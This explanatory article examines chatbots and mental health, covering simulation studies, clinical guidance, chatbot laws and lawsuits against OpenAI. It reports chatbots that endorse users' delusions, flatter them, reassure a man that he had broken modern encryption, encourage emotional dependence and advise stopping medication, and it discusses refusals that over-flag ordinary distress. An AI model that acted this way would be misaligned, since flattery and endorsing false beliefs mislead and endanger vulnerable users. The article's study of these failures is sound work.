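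The third large test covers more kinds of vulnerability. Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues created SIM-VAIL, a system in which simulated users talk to a chatbot over many turns. They built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, mania, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with various aims, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a risky plan. The simulated users had 810 conversations with nine models, an average of three for each pairing of model and profile. The study appeared in Nature Medicine on August 7, 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

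According to the University of Oxford's account of the study, concerning replies were widespread but significantly rarer in newer models. Risk often built up gradually through replies that seemed supportive. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, later exchanges became safer. This is good evidence that early correction changes a simulated conversation. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users get concerning replies.

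Chatbots have also struggled with subtle signs in other tests. Mpathic, a company that evaluates AI systems, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). In another Mpathic test, described by GeekWire, models seldom stated outright falsehoods but reinforced questionable beliefs, especially over many turns.

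### Recognizing distress without acting on it

A chatbot might fail a deluded user because it doesn't recognize the distress, or because it does but still goes along with the delusion. The simulations by Aquilina and colleagues distinguish between these explanations.

They used 30 synthetic users, each with one of three kinds of delusional belief: that an AI was sentient or godlike, that the user had a deep bond with an AI, or that the user had a spiritual mission. An AI model played each user for 16 turns. The conversation began casually, moved through mild and moderate distress, and ended with four turns in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Each delusional conversation had a control with the same user, opening and level of distress but no delusional belief. They produced 4,200 conversations with six models, including tests of different instructions.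 Another AI model scored the replies, and its safety ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B did so in 41% to 61%. The rates in the control conversations, below 6% for all six models, mean little because those users had no delusion to endorse.

OLMo and Qwen directed users to help less often in the delusional conversations, where the user gave the same thoughts of self-harm a spiritual purpose, than in the controls. During the final four turns, OLMo did so at least once in 66% of the control conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude and the larger Llama model directed users to help more often in the delusional conversations.

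The weaker models had not missed the distress. When the researchers asked the models to rate it before replying, they rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of the delusional turns in the final phase, and in 94% to 100% of the control turns. It might seem that asking for such a rating would make the reply safer. In the control conversations it did, cutting the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their usual level. But under delusional framing, another factor of 2.69 applied:

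0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97.

The benefit had almost disappeared. Rating distress did not reduce endorsement of the delusion either. This would make sense if the model was already treating the delusion as true, because its reassurance could then fit the delusion. For example, it might tell a distressed user who believes they are a prophet that their suffering has a purpose.

Asking the model whether the user was delusional, and then having it write guidance for its own reply, was the only approach tested that significantly reduced endorsement under delusional framing. It still did not restore referrals to their level in the control conversations. Having the model summarize the conversation first seemed to increase endorsement, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

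The method also depends on the model recognizing a delusion, and some models were very bad at this. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns in which the user was only distressed. The researchers tested each model as its own detector, but a company could use a better model for detection.

Warmth carried some risk, but the main problem was accepting the user's delusional claims. In the weaker models, 73% to 81% of replies that validated a deluded user's feelings also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm. Models made fewer referrals in conversations with long runs of emotional validation, in both the delusional and the control conversations. Long runs of accepting the user's claims were linked to fewer referrals only in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44, against 0.26 in the controls). These correlations come from simulated conversations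 that never included a persecutory delusion, but they suggest that developers should teach models to question the user's premise early, because making them colder would not fix the main problem.

### What safeguards cost users

A detector like Llama's would treat most distressed people as deluded. A man grieving a divorce might write that he feels his marriage was fated to end, and receive a paragraph about symptoms of psychosis. People with unusual but harmless religious beliefs could often get the same response. In DelusionEval, refusals were most common in the excerpts chosen for metaphysical themes (18.4%, compared with 5.4% overall). Some of those refusals were surely justified, since every excerpt came from someone who had reported harm.

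A refusal can also feel like rejection, particularly to someone who has just been left. Nicholls and colleagues worry that a user may feel abandoned or manipulated if a chatbot helps to build a belief and then suddenly rejects it. The user may keep the belief but have nobody to discuss it with. In their test, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the earlier conversation as a metaphor, while Claude more often admitted its part in the delusion and explained why it was changing course. Claude's approach seems more honest and may be easier to accept, but Nicholls and colleagues did not test either approach on users. Claude was also very warm with Lee, which could make a referral more persuasive or deepen his dependence.

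Chatbots that avoid endorsing delusions can still differ in how much they dismiss emotions. Aquilina and colleagues rated Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71 and GPT-5.5 at 0.38 for dismissing emotions, on a scale from 0 to 2, although both almost never endorsed a delusion. The raters agreed poorly on this scale, so the exact gap is uncertain. The result still suggests that a developer can make a model less dismissive without making it agree with false beliefs.

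Trusted Contact reduces privacy because OpenAI's reviewers have to judge what the user has written before anyone receives an alert. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they expect nobody else to find out. If they learn that a person may read the conversation, they may hide those thoughts or move to a product without such checks. The feature is easier to defend than an automatic alert to the police or to a relative the user fears, because it is optional and the user chooses the contact. But relying on the user to choose a contact means it won't reach people who have nobody to name.

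Changing or withdrawing a companion chatbot can cause grief, as it did when Soulmate shut down and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Moving a sensitive conversation to a safer model creates a smaller version of this problem, because the user may notice that the chatbot's manner has changed just as they confided something painful. Providers should therefore warn users and explain the change plainly, though the risk of distress doesn't justify keeping a dangerous model running.

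### Whether safeguards reduce harm in real users

None of this evidence shows that a company's safeguard has reduced psychosis, suicide attempts or emotional dependence in real users. OpenAI's estimates come closest because they concern actual conversations, but they measure whether replies followed OpenAI's guidelines. A person can ignore an excellent reply, just as Irwin heard sensible doubts from his family and was not persuaded.

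The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence from real people that limiting chatbots' claims of sentience and love could reduce attachment. Its colder chatbots led to less attachment but made no difference to depression and anxiety.

Break reminders have weaker support. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the heaviest users fared worst in the OpenAI and MIT study. But if they used ChatGPT so much because they were lonely, a reminder to stop would not make them less lonely. It might still help someone who has lost track of time late at night. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement reports results for the model's replies but none for the reminders.

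A company as large as OpenAI could run a convincing trial. Suppose it introduced a safeguard for 10 million randomly chosen adults a year before another 10 million. At the round figure of 30 first psychotic episodes a year per 100,000 adults, about 3,000 people in each group would have one. If the safeguard prevented a tenth of these, the groups would differ by 300 cases. The typical difference from chance alone would be about

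√(3,000 + 2,700) ≈ 75,

so the effect would be easy to see. A safeguard that prevented only 1% of episodes would need a far larger trial, and that may be more realistic, because many first episodes have nothing to do with chatbots.

It is harder for the company to learn which users have become ill, because it would need their permission to link their accounts to medical records, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Without medical records, it could still study intermediate outcomes, such as whether reminders lead people to stop writing at night, or whether a user who gets a sound reply is still describing the same mission a week later.

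## Safeguards in clinics, families, courts and law

A relative can notice that someone has stopped sleeping even if that person never tells the chatbot, and a doctor can prescribe treatment. But both first have to learn that a chatbot is involved. Most patients don't mention their chatbot use, according to research by Sentio, which trains therapists. Some are ashamed, but more often they don't realize it matters.

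### Advice to clinicians

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises clinicians to bring up chatbot use themselves and help patients set boundaries on it. According to Sentio's summary, a 2026 article from the same association suggests asking at intake, in a way that makes chatbot use sound normal. The clinician can first find out what has helped and then ask, "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?" In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), the psychiatrist Tom Insel explains that people often tell chatbots what they fear others would judge them for. Patients would probably say less if the clinician's question sounded disapproving.

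Psychiatrists who write about delusions want clinicians to ask more detailed questions. Olisaeloka and colleagues would ask what the patient uses the chatbot for, how human it seems, how much the patient trusts it, and whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, group similar questions under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Attachment has its own heading because a patient can depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. Hudon and colleagues based the headings on the literature and have not validated them.

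Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest reading chat excerpts with the patient. The patient should agree to this and choose what to share, since the logs may contain other people's secrets too. Whole logs are often too long to read. Reading Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT at 250 words a minute would take more than 70 hours.

Once a problem is clear, the usual advice is to limit chatbot use, restore sleep, reduce drug use and strengthen the patient's contact with other people. The doctors who treated the 19-year-old who used the chatbot Noah told him they were concerned that its advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk, and they avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. This seems wise, because a patient can accept that he is in danger without first giving up his belief.

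Experts differ on how quickly patients should cut back on chatbot use. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests reducing problematic use gradually, as with other behavioral addictions. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist, said in a National Academy of Medicine interview that the most important step was to limit chatbot time or remove the chatbot altogether. Shah and Morrin recommend discussing with the patient a plan to restrict access during acute psychosis. The right pace may depend on the patient. A manic patient who writes to a chatbot all night needs to stop soon, while someone who depends on a companion chatbot for comfort may grieve if it is removed suddenly.

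Girgis wants to intervene before a belief reaches 100% conviction, after which he considers psychosis irreversible, though treatable. That seems too strong for these cases, since Ms. A's delusions went away in the hospital, although she later relapsed. Acting early would still make sense if he were wrong, because research shows that people do better the sooner they get specialized care for psychosis, as Stephan Taylor says in Gavin's article.

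Trials support antipsychotic medication and the standard treatments for insomnia, but they don't show that asking about chatbots, reading chat logs or limiting use improves anyone's health. That advice rests on clinical judgment and a few cases, as Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge about their own patient. Long-acting injections reduce relapses in general, but nobody has tested them in patients whose chatbots discourage medication. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* mentions that the association is still developing its guidance. Weak evidence is enough to justify asking patients about chatbot use, which takes a minute, but it is a poorer basis for taking away a chatbot that a patient finds helpful.

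The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes an April 2026 survey in which 36% of psychologists said their patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said theirs were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and each psychologist may see dozens of patients. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond.

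The association also published a guide for users that year. It recommends checking health information with a practitioner, keeping chatbot use from interfering with sleep or social life, and asking the chatbot to challenge one's thinking. The last suggestion may help someone who is still curious about the answer, but Brooks asked for more than 50 reality checks and got reassurance.

### What relatives and former users can do

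Warning signs that relatives may notice include changes in sleep, withdrawal from other people, falling behind at work or school, talk of an AI friend, and secrecy about chatbot use. None of these proves that anything is wrong, and a recent breakup could cause most of them. Taylor advises getting professional help for someone who no longer seems to share other people's reality. In the United States, anyone who is in crisis or worried about someone else can call or text 988.

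Asking the person to spend less time with the chatbot often won't be enough, though Girgis says it "should be adequate". Irwin's family questioned his theory and Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, but both men took the criticism to ChatGPT, which explained it away. Relatives may do better to talk about lost sleep, missed work or money, as doctors did when discussing medication with Noah's patient. Nobody has tested this approach with relatives either.

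The Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped found, has about 200 members, according to Michigan Public. Some have been through a delusional spiral, and others are relatives or friends of people who have. They talk in text channels and weekly audio calls on Discord, a chat platform. Members used to spend a lot of time studying transcripts and learning how language models work, but now they mainly support each other. The moderators say the group doesn't replace professional therapy.

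Meetings between the two kinds of members cause friction. Dex, a cofounder whose marriage ended after his wife began using ChatGPT to communicate with spirits, finds it hardest when someone recently out of a spiral still speaks of their chatbot with reverence. This can upset people who feel they have lost a partner to a chatbot. James, the New Yorker who tried to free ChatGPT, thinks the meetings help people coming out of a spiral see where it could have led.

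Several former users describe what ended their episodes:

- James recognized himself a few paragraphs into the New York Times article about Brooks.
- Joe Alary, an Ontario man, had spent more than $25,000 over five months on an AI companion. He stopped when programmers he had hired found that his files contained meaningless code, as Milton reports.
- Tom Millar, a former correctional officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, had come to believe in his own theory of the Big Bang. He gave it up in October 2025, after his wife left him.

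In each case, something happened outside the conversation that the chatbot had not produced and could not easily explain away, much like the experts' silence in Brooks's case. Millar's separation even had the opposite effect from the one expected of breakups under the proposed chain. But these accounts are recollections, and a manic episode can also end by itself. A person whose mood is already settling may be more willing to accept a programmer's verdict. People who never recovered are also less likely to tell reporters their stories.

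Losing the belief can be dangerous too. Brooks told NPR that he felt ashamed and had suicidal thoughts after he learned from ChatGPT that none of it was real. Relatives should therefore stay close for a while after someone says "I was wrong", even if they feel relieved. The support group may be most useful at this point, because its members can talk about the embarrassment from experience. No trial has compared its members with people who recovered without it.

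### What the law requires

American states have passed the most specific chatbot laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since people use it for much more than that.

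A company that offers such a chatbot must have a protocol to prevent suicidal or self-harm content, and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. These rules cover both adults and minors, but the company must give reminders to take a break, at least every three hours, only to users it knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California law, AB 489, prohibits companies from implying that a licensed health professional is providing a chatbot's replies, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

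New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, according to DeFiore's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. It requires companies to detect suicidal or self-harming statements and refer the user to crisis services. The New York State Legislature's *§ 1702 — Notifications* (2026) also requires companies to tell all users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The state attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties, according to EACCNY, a business association.

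Torres lived in Manhattan, so his case can be used to test the New York law, although the law came too late to help him. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. If the law did apply, Torres would have received about six notices during a 16-hour conversation that he wasn't talking to a human, which he already knew. His question about flying off a building might not have triggered a referral, because the law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury and he was asking whether he would be unhurt.

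In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The act does little to restrict general chatbots that aren't marketed as therapy. Therabot, which reduced symptoms in a randomized trial, could therefore face tighter limits than a general assistant that no one has tested as a treatment.

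| Law or action | Who is protected | Main requirement | Would it help an adult in distress after a breakup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Suicide protocol and crisis referrals | If they express suicidal or self-harming thoughts |
| California AB 489 | All users | No implied health license | Only against false claims of a license |
| New York companion law | People using an AI companion for personal purposes in the state | Crisis referrals and "not a human" notices | Same as SB 243, plus the notices |
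| Illinois therapy act | People seeking therapy | A licensed professional must provide it | Only if someone offers the chatbot as therapy |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry (September 2025) | Mainly children and teenagers | Seven companies had to answer questions | No |
| EU AI Act | Anyone in the EU | Disclosure that a system is AI, and a ban on certain harmful manipulation | Possibly, in extreme cases |
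| UK Online Safety Act | Users of covered services | Action against illegal content, such as encouraging suicide | Only on covered services, and not for delusions alone |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but general chatbots that make no medical claims fall outside its rules. The American Psychological Association wants federal policymakers to address this gap between what companies say a product is for and how people use it. In an American Psychiatric Association survey, 77% of the members who responded supported requiring FDA clearance for AI therapy apps. That requirement would still not cover the general assistants involved in most of the known cases.

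The EU AI Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. A serious mental illness could count as a disability, but a breakup alone probably wouldn't qualify. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more in practice. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm, but only for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

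Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover a chatbot that praises a false theory of physics, because such praise is not illegal.

Suicidal adults therefore have some specific protection, at least in California and New York. An adult who is becoming manic or deluded has much less, because these state laws don't require a company to challenge a false belief or interrupt a delusional spiral.

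### The lawsuits

In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Irwin and Brooks were among the plaintiffs, and four of the suits concerned people who had died.

Brooks alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and released GPT-4o without adequate testing. He wants damages, warning labels, an independent monitor and design changes that reduce dependency. He also wants ChatGPT to automatically report suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts. Milton writes that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI has said it "didn't cut corners".

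The chat logs record much of what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks, but a court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's design was legally defective and whether it caused his breakdown. Brooks also has an email in which an OpenAI support worker described "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". The email is awkward for the company, but it is a reply to an upset customer and not a finding about the product.

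In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general warned OpenAI and 12 other companies in a letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits and procedures for reporting harmful incidents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

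OpenAI has called the private cases heartbreaking and says it is working with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. In response to the states, it pointed to its protections for young users and said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It made its fullest legal defense in November 2025, in an earlier case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company could make similar arguments against an adult plaintiff, citing earlier illness, drugs or lost sleep.

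Causation will be difficult to prove with statistics. American civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Statistics alone could meet that standard only if heavy chatbot use more than doubled the risk of psychosis, and no study has measured how much it raises the risk. Plaintiffs will have to rely mostly on their own chat logs, which may be enough for a narrower claim, for example that a reply persuaded someone to stop taking medication.

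### Who should be responsible

The case for holding companies responsible is that they choose how their chatbots behave. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, and later models endorse delusions much less often in tests, so a safer design was evidently possible. It is less clear that OpenAI could have built one by May 2025. But the company had publicly acknowledged sycophancy by then, which makes it harder to call the risk unforeseeable.

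Defenders of user autonomy reply that adults may discuss simulation theory or past lives with anyone they like. Ms. A even urged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". This is a good argument against banning strange conversations, but it doesn't excuse false answers to sincere questions. Brooks repeatedly asked whether his discovery was real. He needed an accurate answer to make his own decision, but ChatGPT told him he had broken modern encryption.

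A law against "affirming delusions" would also raise a free speech problem, because officials would have to decide which beliefs count as delusions, and the law could easily reach unpopular religions. A rule about crisis referrals or false claims of a medical license is much easier to write without judging anyone's worldview. American courts have not treated free speech as an automatic defense for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a case against Character.AI proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company later agreed to settle, so the case won't resolve whether such output is protected.

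A conversation can also do harm without containing a false belief. In 2025 Austin Gordon told ChatGPT he wanted to get back together with the woman he had just broken up with. According to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, ChatGPT told him it was a bad idea for now, which may have been sound advice. It also wrote, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise." Gordon later died by suicide at 40, after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The promise may have comforted him that night while making it easier not to call anyone else. It is unclear from the excerpt whether the promise contributed to his death.

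If companies respond to lawsuits by refusing to discuss distress at all, some users will lose the only support they have. Sentio cites a March 2026 poll in which 28% of adults aged 18 to 29 had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Uninsured adults were especially likely to do so, and most people who sought this support never followed up with a clinician. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing chatbot conversations, 41% said the patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. A duty to avoid the worst replies need not end this support, because a chatbot can listen to someone after a breakup without claiming to love them or inventing a mission for them.

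The automatic reports that Brooks wants would be harder to justify. OpenAI's estimate corresponded to 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If five in seven of those were false alarms, as in the earlier worked example, ChatGPT would wrongly tell the emergency contacts of 400,000 users in a single week, some of them the users' former partners, that the user might be psychotic.
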